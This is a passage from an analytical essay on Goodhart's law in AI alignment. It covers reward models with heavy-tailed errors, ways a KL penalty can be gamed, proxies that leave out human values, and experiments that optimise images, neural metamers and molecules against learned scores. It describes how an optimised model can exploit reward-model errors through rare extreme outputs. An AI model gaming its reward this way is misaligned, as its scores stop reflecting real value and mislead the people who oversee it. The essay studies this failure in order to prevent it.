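These labels don't match the earlier ones. A power-law error on values between 0 and 1 counts as strong under the 2024 definition, because the correlation turns negative, but as weak under the 2025 definition, because real value falls to 0.5 rather than 0. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses "benign" in yet another way, for cases where value has a heavier tail than error.

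The technical term "benign" also covers fewer cases than "benign mismatch". If an exponential error leaves real value on a plateau of 0.99, the mismatch is benign because harder optimisation does no harm, but Majka and El-Mhamdi would call the outcome "weak". Conversely, the one-in-a-million example counts as "no Goodhart" under their definitions, which only concern very high thresholds, but a designer working between 16 and 20 bits has an exploitable mismatch.

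The 2025 paper is inconsistent about the sign of the error. Its model section defines value as score plus error, but its results depend on score being value plus error.

### When large errors fall on bad cases

An error that is independent of real value can at worst cancel the benefit of selection, leaving average value where it started, because choosing cases for a random error amounts to choosing them at random. Average value can fall far below that point when the error depends on the value.

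El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which average real value falls without limit as optimisation gets stronger. At every level of real value, the error averages zero and has the same variance, so checking either would reveal nothing unusual. But the error has a thicker tail in worse cases, so extreme scores come mostly from the worst ones.

Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example of their strong outcome in which value is exponential, with a mean of 1 and a minimum of 0, and large errors fall mostly on cases with very little value. If the smallest possible error is η and the exponent s sets how quickly large errors become rare, the average real value above a high threshold m is about

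(η / m)^(s − 1)

With η = 1 and s = 3, the average real value is about 0.0001 at a threshold of 100. Majka and El-Mhamdi point out that real value falls faster with a lighter tail (a larger s). The apparent conflict with the earlier points about heavy tails comes from measuring optimisation by the threshold. With a lighter tail, fewer cases reach the threshold, and by the author's calculation the share that does is also about (η / m)^(s − 1). After k bits of pressure, the average value is therefore about 2^−k, whatever the tail. The harm in this example comes from which cases get the large errors.

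Even a light-tailed error can limit the gain in real value if the error depends on value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, value is standard normal, and the error is normal with mean zero and variance 4. If the two were independent, the average value of cases above the threshold would rise by about 0.2 for each point added to the threshold, without limit. But in the example, the error is zero whenever value is outside the range from −1 to 1. This makes the score more accurate, and it is still right on average at every level of value. However, excellent cases no longer get errors that raise their scores, while mediocre ones still do, so mediocre cases come to dominate the top scores. Kwa and colleagues say that average value then goes to zero, but a direct calculation gives a limit of 1, because the cases above the threshold are increasingly those at the top of the mediocre range. Either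 way, making the score more accurate for the best cases removes the unlimited gain.

Commenters on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* thought the weakest part of the model was its assumption that error is independent of real value. One commenter pointed out that smiles are normally a good sign of happy people, but are no evidence of happiness in a world full of lifeless copies of smiling faces. In that world the relationship between smiles and happiness has changed, which is different from adding random noise to real value. The post's authors agreed that independence is a strong assumption, but said they wanted to show that bad outcomes are possible even with it. That seems a fair defence of the negative theorems. The reassuring theorems, however, need independence to be at least approximately true, and there is little reason to expect that of a learned concept.

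### Why a KL penalty may not help

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a language model to get high scores from a reward model, a network trained on human judgements to score an AI's outputs. They usually subtract a penalty for the KL divergence between the trained model and the original. They hope this will keep the trained model's outputs close to the kind on which the reward model is accurate.

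Kwa and colleagues prove that, with heavy-tailed scores, some models reach an average score as high as one likes with a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. The construction is simple. Choose a very high score t, and raise the probability of scores above t to c/t, for some fixed c. This adds at least about c to the average score, and its cost in KL divergence is roughly

(c / t) · log( (c / t) / P(X > t) )

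If the error is heavy-tailed, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t increases. This doesn't happen when the error is light-tailed, and a limit on KL divergence then also limits the average score.

Suppose the error follows a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a heavy-tailed curve that Kwa and colleagues use as an illustration. Errors above 1,000 then occur about once in a billion cases. A model that produces them 1% of the time raises its average score by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.22 bits from the original model. A model that produces errors above 100,000 once in every 10,000 outputs gains the same 15 points with a divergence of 0.0035 bits. If the error were normal with the same variance, gaining 15 points would require a divergence of at least 54 bits. These numbers are again the author's own.

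The second model behaves just like the original except for that one output in 10,000. It scores far better but provides no more real value. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. A commenter on the earlier post objected that ending up where you started isn't much of a catastrophe. One of the post's authors replied that the name was meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", where a network loses a skill completely, and that for a very capable system even the starting point might be dangerous. The objection is right about the mathematics, because the theorem shows only a failure to gain value. A loss below the starting point requires an error that depends on value.

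The theorem also shows only that such models exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence would both keep growing, which might still allow real value to improve. They are more worried about training with a fixed limit on KL divergence. They consider a model that can vary three things: the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits an error, and how large those errors are. Once the average score is high, making the errors larger raises it more than improving ordinary answers does, so the model can give up quality to stay within the limit.

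Capping the score prevents infinite rewards for absurd outputs, but the cap has to be set at the right level. In the one-in-a-million example, treating all scores above 4.1 as equal preserves an average real value of 4.1, but a cap of 10 would not help if the search reaches it. A cap can also hide real differences in value. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system, whose actual profits are heavy-tailed. A capped reward would not reflect how large its biggest gains and losses were.

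Another remedy is to penalise the average of w² instead of the KL divergence, where w is the factor by which optimisation multiplies a case's probability. The previous section showed that this average limits how much the error can grow. In the Student example, adding 15 to the average error requires an average w² of at least 75, whatever the method. The model that adds this much error through one output in 10,000 has an average w² of about 9 million, so a limit on average w² would rule it out, although its KL divergence is almost zero.

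Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove guarantees of this kind in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They use Rényi divergence, a family of measures that penalise large values of w more heavily than KL divergence does. For tails that shrink like exp(−t^θ), with θ below 1 in the heavy-tailed case, limiting the Rényi divergence also limits the average score. Best-of-N can never make w larger than N, so its average score grows at most in proportion to (log N)^(1/θ).

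These results limit how far errors can inflate the score, but they don't guarantee that real value improves. The trained model also can't become vastly more likely than the original to reach any particular outcome, a drawback raised in a comment under *When is Goodhart catastrophic* about a similar result by Cassidy Laidlaw. The method is therefore probably most useful when the original model is already capable of what people want from it.

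### What the tails of real reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues measured the scores of two fairly small open reward models, Starling 7B and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Starling also scored 16,000 texts from the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores and Starling's scores on Llama's texts looked roughly normal. An outlier made Starling's scores on random tokens harder to interpret, but on balance they also seemed consistent with a light tail.

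They then searched for high-scoring inputs by repeatedly swapping tokens to increase the score. The best sequence they found scored only about 2.2, and Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. A model that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence from Llama of more than 13 nats (about 19 bits), while its average score would rise by less than 0.03, so a KL penalty would easily discourage this behaviour.

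This is good evidence that the trick with heavy tails did not work on these models under ordinary sampling, but much weaker evidence about what a stronger search would find. A sample of 16,000 texts covers about 14 bits of selection and would have only a 1.6% chance of including any of the errors in the one-in-a-million example. The direct search went further, but it ran for 1,000 steps in a space of more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and Kwa and colleagues say they can't rule out worse errors elsewhere.

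How heavy the tail is also depends on what produces the cases. The same reward model can give light-tailed scores to text from one language model and heavy-tailed scores to the outputs of a search designed to fool it. Zhang and colleagues describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, but report heavy-tailed scores when they attack a reward model through its input tokens. An optimiser strong enough to find such inputs is working outside the base distribution on which the tail was measured.

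The same limitation applies to methods that adjust to the tail for each prompt, because an estimate made from the candidate answers can't reveal an error that none of them contains. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) describes a method that estimates the tail from the candidates' scores, then selects more cautiously when it is heavy. The paper reports better results than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. In that paper, a heavy tail means that many answers score close to a fixed maximum, which is nearly the reverse of a rare, enormous error.

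Strong optimisation could lower real value even if every reward model's errors were light-tailed. Earlier experiments on other reward models had found real quality falling under strong optimisation, which cannot happen in Kwa and colleagues' model if the error is light-tailed and independent of value. They think the most likely explanation is that the error depends on value, because the features that earn an undeserved high score may also make an answer worse. They also mention that those reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to measure real value as well as score at the extremes.

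## When the learned concept leaves something out

The models so far treat a mismatch as an error added to real value. A learned concept can also leave out a feature people care about. An optimiser then gains nothing by protecting that feature, and if the feature uses resources that could go elsewhere, it gains by reducing the feature.

Suppose the real value of an outcome is x times y, where x and y might be the amounts of friendship and novelty in people's lives, and an optimiser has 100 units to divide between them. The best split is 50 each, for a real value of 2,500. If the learned concept omits y, the optimiser puts all 100 units into x, and the real value falls to 0. If the concept includes both features but weights them 55 to 45, scoring an outcome as x^0.55 · y^0.45, the optimiser puts 55 units into x and 45 into y, for a real value of 2,475, which is only 1% below the best.

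If the concept gives x a share a of the total weight, the optimiser spends 100a on x, and the fraction of value lost is

(2a − 1)²

Small errors in the weights cost little because the loss grows with their square. Weights of 60 to 40 lose 4%, and 75 to 25 lose 25%. At 99 to 1 the loss is 96%, so a token weight is not much better than none. (These figures, and the variations on this example below, are the author's own arithmetic.)

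With twice the budget, the 55-to-45 concept still gets 99% of the best value, so more power makes outcomes better and the mismatch is benign. A concept that omits y ends up with a value of 0 at any budget, but the harm may not appear at first. Suppose that x starts at 20 and y at 30, with half the budget unspent. If an optimiser for x uses the unspent half first, x rises to 70 and real value rises from 600 to 2,100. The optimiser then has to take from y to raise x further, and real value falls to 0.

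### The theorem and what it needs

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of this. They describe the world by L attributes, and people want more of each. The optimiser is given a proxy that depends on fewer than L of them. All the attributes share one limit, C(s) ≤ 0, where C rises with every attribute, so reducing one always makes room to increase another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

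If the optimiser settles in a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its floor. Otherwise, the optimiser could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed room to raise an included one, and get a higher score. This alone need not be a disaster, because the floor might be acceptable.

The main theorem is that, for any level of real utility u, however low, optimising the proxy eventually pushes real utility to u or below if an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. This holds for every proxy that omits something, provided that, for each level of real utility, the feasible states at or above that level form a compact set. Roughly, this condition means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.

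To see why, pick the state with the highest proxy score among the feasible states worth at least u. Compactness guarantees that one exists. The optimiser can beat that state's score by taking a little from an omitted attribute and adding to an included one. Any state that scores higher must be worth less than u, because the one we picked has the highest score among those worth at least u. An optimiser that keeps raising the score therefore ends up below u, whatever algorithm it uses.

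Several assumptions carry this argument, and each can fail:

- The attributes compete for the same limited resources.
- The optimiser pushes the proxy as far as it will go, and nobody changes the proxy on the way.
- Trade-offs eventually turn bad. If real value is x + 2y, the limit is on x + y, and x has no floor, then swapping x for y is an improvement forever, and a concept that omits x does no harm. The theorem runs in both directions: without compactness, some incomplete proxy and some path of optimisation keep bringing real utility back above a fixed level.
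- The floor is low. If a law kept y at 20 or more in the worked example, the optimiser would stop at 80 times 20, or 1,600, which is 64% of the best value.

To describe when trade-offs become harmful, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also define an attribute's sensitivity as (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ), the real utility gained per unit of the shared limit used. Under some technical conditions, trade-offs become harmful if every attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows. This can happen because each further unit of the attribute adds less utility or uses more of the shared limit.

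Their illustration is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Real value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy. As the system optimises the proxy, real value rises at first, levels off, and then falls below where it started. By the author's calculation, it ends at 14.1, which is 29% below the best possible value of 20. Leaving out only one attribute would lose 13%. Real value doesn't become "arbitrarily low" because the example breaks the theorem's assumption that C, the function that limits resources, always rises as an attribute increases. Squares grow again below zero, so pushing an attribute into negative numbers uses up resources instead of freeing them, and the damage stops at zero.

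### Wrong weights can be as bad as a missing feature

The 1% loss depended on the form of the learned concept as well as its weights. If the concept instead scores an outcome as 0.55x + 0.45y, each unit of the budget adds more to the score when spent on x than on y, however much x there already is. The optimiser therefore spends everything on x, and real value is 0. This concept includes both features with the same weights as before, but it leaves out that x is worth little without y.

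| Real value | Best possible | y omitted | 55 to 45, right form | 55 to 45, added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x · y | 2,500 | 0 | 2,475 | 0 |
| √x + √y | 14.14 | 10 | 14.07 | 10 |
| x + y | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

*Real value after optimising each learned concept with a budget of 100.*

Omitting a feature removes all the value only in the top row, where neither feature has value without the other. In the middle row, each feature helps on its own with diminishing returns, and omitting one removes 29% of the value. In the bottom row, the features are interchangeable, so omitting one removes none.

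Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove a general result about concepts that include every attribute but trade them off wrongly. They took up the question partly because Neth (2026) had criticised Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell for considering only proxies with missing attributes. The Pareto frontier is the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling. If the feasible states are bounded, optimising some concept that rises with every attribute will bring real value down to a given level η or below exactly when some point on that frontier is worth η or less. In their restaurant example, software that optimises for both meals served and customer satisfaction can still end up serving as many meals as possible with no satisfaction.

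The result proves that such concepts exist but, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge, not that training is likely to produce one. Driving real value to the lowest feasible level also requires an oddly shaped set of feasible states. Still, the result shows that a complete list of what people care about would not be enough.

Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, asks what human values must be like for maximising a proxy to be bad. He imagines a robot on a row of three squares. It thinks there is a 50.1% chance that its designers want it on the left square and a 49.9% chance that they want it on the right, and it has no way to find out more. Its best policy is to stay on the left forever. Armstrong argues that this is correct, even though it looks like a typical Goodhart failure. Moving back and forth would waste turns on the middle square. So if each turn on the right square is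 worth the same as the last, even someone who wanted the robot there would have accepted a policy of staying on the more probable square, before knowing which one that was.

The answer changes when Armstrong adds diminishing returns, letting the reward for each further turn on a square shrink slowly, as 1/(log n + 1) after n turns. With any discount on future rewards, the best policy then keeps going back to both squares, as long as neither of the two probabilities is zero. He suggests that people fear Goodhart's law partly because they know their values have diminishing returns, while the models they reason with are linear. For example, doubling the friendship in the universe would not seem to them to make up for losing all the fun.

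He also says that small errors have small effects on a rounded Pareto frontier but can push the outcome to one end of a flat one. The budget line in the worked example is flat, so optimising the concept that adds up x and y leads to one end. If the limit were x² + y² ≤ 5,000 instead, 50 of each would still be the best split, but each extra unit of either feature would use up more of the limit than the last. Optimising the same concept would then give about 55 of x and 45 of y, a loss of only 2%.

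Armstrong proposes building diminishing returns into what the AI learns. Commenters on the post pointed out that the exact rate may be hard to infer, and that if the AI is unsure between several rates, whichever candidate diminishes most slowly might dominate its decisions. Armstrong answered that rescaling the candidates would prevent this. Rescaling helps with that problem, but the AI would still need some evidence about the rates.

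There is a little experimental evidence on how the effects of missing features and wrong weights differ. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents with increasingly large networks on nine faulty rewards in four simulated environments. Four of the rewards gave the wrong weights to the right considerations, and larger networks lowered true reward in only one of these. Two others omitted a cost altogether, the political cost of restrictions in an epidemic and the cost of treatment in insulin dosing, and both did harm. In the epidemic, agents with larger networks imposed restrictions before there were clear signs of infection, which kept both hospital load and the average level of restrictions low but had a political cost that the reward did not count.

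That fits the idea that omission is worse, but nine hand-made rewards are weak evidence. The count also depends on how one measures optimisation. In one video game, a misweighted reward did no harm as networks grew, but training on it for longer eventually lowered the true reward.

### "Value is Fragile"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known argument that omission is catastrophic in his essay *Value is Fragile* (2009). He argued that a future that does not inherit human values reliably and in detail would contain almost nothing of worth. His main example is boredom. A mind with nearly all human values, but without a dislike of repetition, might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time.

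He gives two other cases. In one, a mind values the feelings people enjoy but not what the feelings are about, so it has the sensation of discovery without discovering anything. In the other, a mind makes real discoveries but nobody is conscious to enjoy them, though he isn't sure this is possible. He claims that more than one omission would be fatal on its own, but not that every omission would be. In another essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, he writes that losing any one of sympathy, boredom or consciousness would destroy most of the future's expected value.

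In the table's terms, Yudkowsky claims that human values look like the top row, at least for a few features. That is plausible for consciousness, because it is hard to say what friendship or discovery would be worth if nobody experienced them. It is less clear for boredom. A single wonderful experience repeated forever would be a terrible waste, but many people would probably rate it above an empty universe, which puts boredom closer to the middle row. The essay relies on thought experiments and a long series of earlier posts, and it doesn't try to measure how much of the value would survive. Even a 29% loss would be enormous if a strong optimiser controlled the whole future.

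### What makes an omission less harmful

If the omitted feature does not compete with the included ones, maximising them does not require reducing it. Suppose y has its own supply, fixed at 50. Putting the whole budget into x then gives 100 times 50, or 5,000, the same result as if y had been included. This is probably common for weak systems. A program that improves train timetables has little use for the resources that go into friendship. But matter, energy and human attention are useful for nearly any goal, so a more powerful optimiser will find more features whose resources it can use for something else.

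In the comments under his post, Armstrong noted that goals don't always conflict when resources are limited, since most of the economy benefits several parties at once. That seems right while the total is growing. Another commenter pointed out that gaining resources can help every goal, but spending a unit on one goal means not spending it on another. An omission can therefore look harmless during growth and start to do damage when the growth ends, as in the example that rose to 2,100 before falling.

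An omitted feature may also rise along with an included one. If each unit of x brings a tenth of a unit of y without using extra resources, an optimiser for x alone ends with 100 of x and 10 of y, worth 1,000 out of a possible 2,778. If each unit of x brings half a unit of y, the optimiser reaches the maximum of 5,000, so the omission does no harm. However, x has to produce y. If the two only tend to occur together in ordinary cases, the optimiser may find a source of x that uses fewer resources and brings no y.

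It might also help if the optimiser knows that something is missing. In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong writes the true utility as U = V + W, where V is the proxy and W is whatever the proxy gets wrong. If the AI considers W and −W equally likely, the average of W is zero, and its best policy is simply to maximise V. But suppose that it also knows that maximising V, a policy he calls π_V, would turn out worse by U than some default policy π₀. Rearranging that inequality gives

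W(π₀) − W(π_V) > V(π_V) − V(π₀) ≥ 0

This restriction rules out more than half of the possible errors, so W no longer averages zero and the AI will not simply maximise V. The restriction also tightens as the AI gets better at maximising V.

A commenter objected that knowing π_V is bad may rule out only that one policy. If W could be almost anything, the AI can choose a slightly different policy that is just as extreme, and the knowledge about π_V is no evidence against it. A reply conceded that a single bit of information doesn't help much. The method would need further assumptions about how errors on similar policies are related.

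Another commenter tested the idea on a case where the learned concept omits a feature. Real utility is x + 2y, with x + y limited to 20. In every example the optimiser learned from, y was 10, so it did not learn that y matters, and it maximises x. Starting from x = 2, utility rises from 22 to 30 as x reaches 10. Beyond that point x can grow only by taking from y, and utility falls to 20 when y reaches 0. The commenter argued that the optimiser could not work out when to stop even if it had been told that exactly one feature was missing, along with the general form of the utility and the limit. If the missing feature were worth less than x, stopping at 10 would be a mistake.

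An optimiser that held the omitted attribute y at 10 and used only the spare resources would be safe but not optimal, ending at 30, compared with 20 for blind maximisation and 40 for the true optimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that if every omitted attribute stays constant and the proxy is right about the rest, all gains in the proxy are real gains. They admit that holding a large and unknown set of attributes constant is hard. They also consider letting people regularly revise the proxy to include whichever attributes currently have the highest sensitivity. In their model this reliably improves real utility, provided that the optimiser doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and leaves them free to make the revisions.

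### Would a convergent concept have gaps?

The natural abstraction hypothesis gives some reason to expect a learned concept to weight features wrongly rather than omit them. Boredom affects what people watch, what they buy and when they leave their jobs, so a system that predicts people well almost certainly has to represent it. *Value is Fragile* is mostly about what a mind would value if nobody gave it human values. Yudkowsky argues that most optimisers would explore only as much as was efficient and then repeat the best option they had found. Even if that is true, it doesn't imply that an AI that learned about human values from human data would leave out boredom.

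This reassurance applies only to features that vary in the data. The natural-latent theorem limits only an average, and a feature that is nearly always present contributes very little to it. If a yes-or-no feature is missing in one case out of 1,000, leaving it out of the learned concept adds at most 0.011 bits to that average, by the author's calculation. Two minds could therefore agree almost perfectly by the theorem's standard even if one of them doesn't represent the feature at all.

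Consciousness is a worrying case because practically everyone whose behaviour appears in the data was conscious, so ordinary behaviour gives a learner little reason to distinguish conscious beings from those with no inner experience. It also gives little reason to distinguish discovering something from feeling that one has, since people who felt they had discovered something often had. A language model has an advantage here because it can also learn these distinctions from the many discussions people have written about lives of simulated pleasure and beings with no inner experience.

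Even if a system represents a feature, training may leave that feature out of its goal. Armstrong thinks the hardest condition to secure is that the ideal reward is among the candidates and is not specially penalised. A learner that prefers simple concepts would penalise it, because the full set of human values is more complicated than a version with one feature removed. The goal could also easily omit a dislike of repetition if raters judge one answer at a time, because their ratings would contain no information about whether a million answers are all alike.

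Even if the learned concept includes every feature, it may combine them incorrectly. Wentworth's doubts about whether values are natural abstractions are relevant here, because an AI with excellent concepts of friendship and novelty could still trade one for the other at the wrong rate.

Ordinary data may do little to settle this. Suppose most lives in the data have between 45 and 55 of both x and y. The linear score 50x + 50y − 2,500 then matches the real value, x times y, to within 25 points out of 2,500. A learner could hardly tell the two apart from these lives, but at 100 of x and none of y, the linear score is still 2,500 and the real value is 0. A few good examples of lopsided lives, such as people with plenty of friends and nothing new to do, would correct the learned concept more than many more examples of balanced lives would.

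## What searching for extreme examples of a learned concept has produced

For more than ten years, researchers have run strong optimisers on learned concepts involving pictures, molecules and board games, and inspected the results. Nobody can do this with a learned concept of a good life, but the experiments bear on a long-running dispute about whether a machine's concept of a human face is evidence about how well machines could learn human values.

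### The dispute over faces

In *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019), Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, doubted that every gap, however small, between a description of what people want and what is truly good would lose nearly everything of value. The usual examples omit something entirely, such as consciousness, which she compared to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. Machine learning systems rarely make that kind of mistake. Their impression of a face is imperfect but usually looks very much like a face. If AI systems learn values equally well, their slightly wrong values might produce a future that people would call wonderful, though not the best possible.

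Grace also thought that much of the fear depended on a single AI taking over quickly with its values fixed forever. If people can keep correcting their systems, the outcome depends on whether the errors do harm faster than people can fix them.

Grace returned to the comparison in 2022, pointing to a website of realistic faces that a neural network had generated. Nate Soares of MIRI replied that he would take notice when the picture a network rates as most face-like looks human. The website used a generative adversarial network, in which a generator turns random numbers into pictures and a discriminator scores them on whether they look like real photographs. Setting the generator's random numbers to their most probable values gives a normal face, but this doesn't imply that the picture with the highest score among all possible pictures would also look human.

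A commenter defended Soares by arguing that the most probable essay under a model of human writing might be one word repeated to the end of the page. Someone who wants an excellent essay needs a score that still tracks quality among the best essays, and a model of typical essays doesn't provide one. Others answered that nobody makes faces by maximising a discriminator's score, and that face generators work well because they don't work that way. That seems right about faces, but an AI meant to find better plans than people have found must rank plans somehow, so the accuracy of its ranking at the top matters.

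The two sides also disagreed about what machines learn from data. Wentworth objected to Grace that "a small distance" has no fixed meaning, because two futures that a network represents as nearly identical might be very different to a person. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, expected networks with richer data, including touch and interaction with objects, to learn roughly the human concept of a tree. Wentworth agreed about trees but not about values, partly because values depend on situations that never arise, so a system can predict the world well without learning human values.

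In an older version of this argument, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed machines that learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then act to increase it. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence with this goal might fill the universe with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard answered in 2006 that by the time a superintelligence existed, recognition software would be more accurate than people and would not mistake a tiny picture for a happy person. His answer depends on the assumption that software accurate on ordinary cases will also be accurate on whatever an optimiser finds. Researchers have since tested that assumption on images.

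If V(x) is the learned score and U(x) the human one, an adversary trying to fool the system looks for a large V(x) − U(x), while an optimiser that trusts the system looks for a large V(x). An adversary's success proves that errors exist, but not that such an optimiser would run into them. One commenter on Grace's essay suggested checking whether it would by looking at the pictures that most strongly trigger an image classifier.

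### Pictures evolved for high confidence

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, had already done almost exactly this. They took a network trained on about 1.3 million examples to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They generated pictures with an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps those that raise the network's confidence in some category. One version changed individual pixels, and the other changed a small program that draws patterns with symmetry and repetition.

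The pattern-drawing version worked better. After 5,000 generations, the median confidence across categories was about 88%, and for many categories it was above 99%. People could not recognise most of the pictures. Some showed a feature of the labelled object, such as the yellow and black stripes of a school bus or the red stitching of a baseball, but not the rest of it.

The algorithm selected pictures only for the network's confidence, as an optimiser that relied on the network's scores would, so the result supports Soares. But a real photograph of a starfish can also get 99% confidence, and confidence can't exceed 100%, so the evolved pictures scored about the same as real ones. Strange patterns vastly outnumber photographs among all possible arrangements of pixels, so a search that starts from random patterns will probably reach a strange one first. In the terms used earlier, the network's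 false acceptances are extremely rare among photographs but extremely common in the space being searched.

Nguyen and colleagues also added the fooling pictures to the training data under a separate label, retrained the network, and evolved new pictures against it. For the photograph classifier, median confidence in the new pictures fell from 88% to 12%. Retraining did not work for a simpler network that read handwritten digits. After 15 rounds, evolution still produced unrecognisable pictures that scored over 99% confidence. Nguyen's team suggested that the fooling pictures are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits.

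A human brain might do no better. A participant in the face dispute guessed that a picture optimised to excite one person's face-detecting neurons would look monstrous. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) tried something close to this in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, evolving pictures to excite single neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys. The pictures often excited the neurons more than any natural photograph did, and some contained distorted, face-like fragments. But one neuron isn't a whole concept, and a monkey or a person would judge such a picture with many other neurons too.

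### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training minimises the average error on the training photographs. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst error near each photograph:

average over photographs of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of the error on x + δ ]

Here δ is a change to the pixels of photograph x, and ε limits the size of that change. Each training step searches for the small change that most increases the network's error, then trains the network to answer correctly despite that change.

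In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) searched for images that scored highly on a network trained this way. They started from a blurry random picture with roughly the colours and layout of the category, then repeatedly changed the pixels to increase the network's score for that category. This produced recognisable images of dogs, birds and buildings. The same procedure filled in missing parts of photographs and turned images of horses into images of zebras.

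These pictures got 259 on the Inception score, a common measure of how clear and varied generated pictures are, while BigGAN, the best dedicated generator of the time, got 233. The higher score deserves little weight, because the Inception score is calculated using another classifier, and pictures optimised for one classifier may score well with another without looking better to people. The recognisable shapes are better evidence, since anyone can see them.

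The robust network was also less accurate on ordinary photographs. Among models that members of the same group released in 2019, a standard network correctly classified about 76% of ImageNet test photographs, and the version trained against changes of the size used here correctly classified about 58%. So the concept that agreed with people less often was the safer one to optimise. This is a real example of the earlier hypothetical choice between a concept that is slightly off everywhere and one that is usually right but occasionally disastrous.

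It is not completely clear why the search behaves so differently. The training only covers changes up to size ε, and the search moves much further. One plausible explanation is that a network under attack can't rely on faint textures, because small changes erase them, so it comes to rely on larger shapes that people also use. To increase such a network's score for "dog", the search then has to produce something that looks like a dog. The formula doesn't guarantee this for images far from the training photographs.

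Adversarially trained networks still make many errors when someone searches for them. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) studied CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories that ordinary networks classify almost perfectly. Their best network got 74% right when an attacker could change every pixel slightly. They predicted that larger networks and more data would slowly raise this to about 90%. When they showed people some of the attacked pictures, human accuracy also seemed to level off near 90%, because some of the changes had altered what the picture showed. In those cases, the network and the person may both be right to reject the original label, and counting them as machine errors would exaggerate the mismatch between machine and human concepts.

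### Inputs that look the same to only one model

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, searched for inputs that matched a network's response to a natural example, rather than for a high score as in the searches so far. They took a natural picture or a recording of a spoken word, measured the network's activity at one stage of processing, and adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same activity. They called the result a model metamer, after the term for two different mixtures of light that look the same colour. The network gave the metamer the same label as the original.

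They then asked people to identify the metamers, with 16 categories to choose from in the visual experiments. Metamers from the early stages of a network were usually easy to recognise. Those from late stages, where a network's representations should be closest to concepts, were often completely unrecognisable, with performance near chance. This held for networks trained with and without labels, and for both visual and auditory networks. Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, but still not fully recognisable.

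Other networks often failed to recognise the metamers too, and the metamers they did recognise tended to be the ones people recognised. Each network therefore seems to ignore some differences that neither people nor other networks ignore. This counts against a strong version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, in which separately trained systems learn the same concept. It is compatible with a weaker version, because metamers start as noise and lie far outside the base distribution, where the natural-latent theorem guarantees almost nothing.

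The result also suggests that a designer could train a second network separately and reject any input on which the two disagree. This should often catch errors peculiar to one network, but it would protect less well against an optimiser that can search for inputs that satisfy both.

Feather and colleagues found that some changes to a network's design made its metamers easier to recognise without making it more resistant to small adversarial changes to its input. The two properties are therefore partly separate, and a designer who tested only resistance to attack could miss metamers that people can't recognise.

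### Molecules that please one predictor

Chemists have run into the same problem with a score they care about for its own sake. A drug-design program can search for molecules that a predictor rates as likely to act on a given protein. In *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) asked whether such molecules were promising or whether the search had merely exploited the predictor.

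Renz and colleagues split the data on each protein into two halves and trained three predictors. The search optimised the score from one predictor, which was trained on the first half. One control predictor was trained on the same half with a different random seed, and the other was trained on the second half. During the search, the optimised score rose well above both control scores. The control trained on different data usually gave the lower score of the two, and in some runs the control scores stopped rising or fell while the optimised score kept rising. They concluded that the search was partly exploiting quirks of the predictor it used and of that predictor's training data.

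Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) disputed this reading in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*. Each data set had only hundreds of molecules, and even before any optimisation, existing molecules that scored highly on the first predictor scored lower on the controls. The gap that Renz and colleagues reported was about what one would expect from this disagreement between the predictors. When Langevin and colleagues used predictors that agreed better on existing molecules, the search found molecules that also scored highly on the controls.

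Their reply makes sense given the regressional effect. Suppose two predictors have normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.5. A molecule 3 standard deviations above average on one will be, on average, 1.5 above on the other. If the first score rises to 4, the second should rise to 2. The gap has grown from 1.5 to 2, but the molecule has improved by both standards, so the gap alone isn't evidence of an exploitable mismatch, though a falling control score would be.

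This explains the gaps better than it explains the runs where control scores fell. It also mostly shifts the problem to the predictor, since one that disagrees with its controls on existing molecules is still a bad target for a strong search. In this case, though, the designers could have found the weakness before optimising anything. Neither group made and tested the molecules. The controls are also learned concepts, so molecules that all three predictors score highly could still do nothing in a test tube.

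### Circular groups in Go

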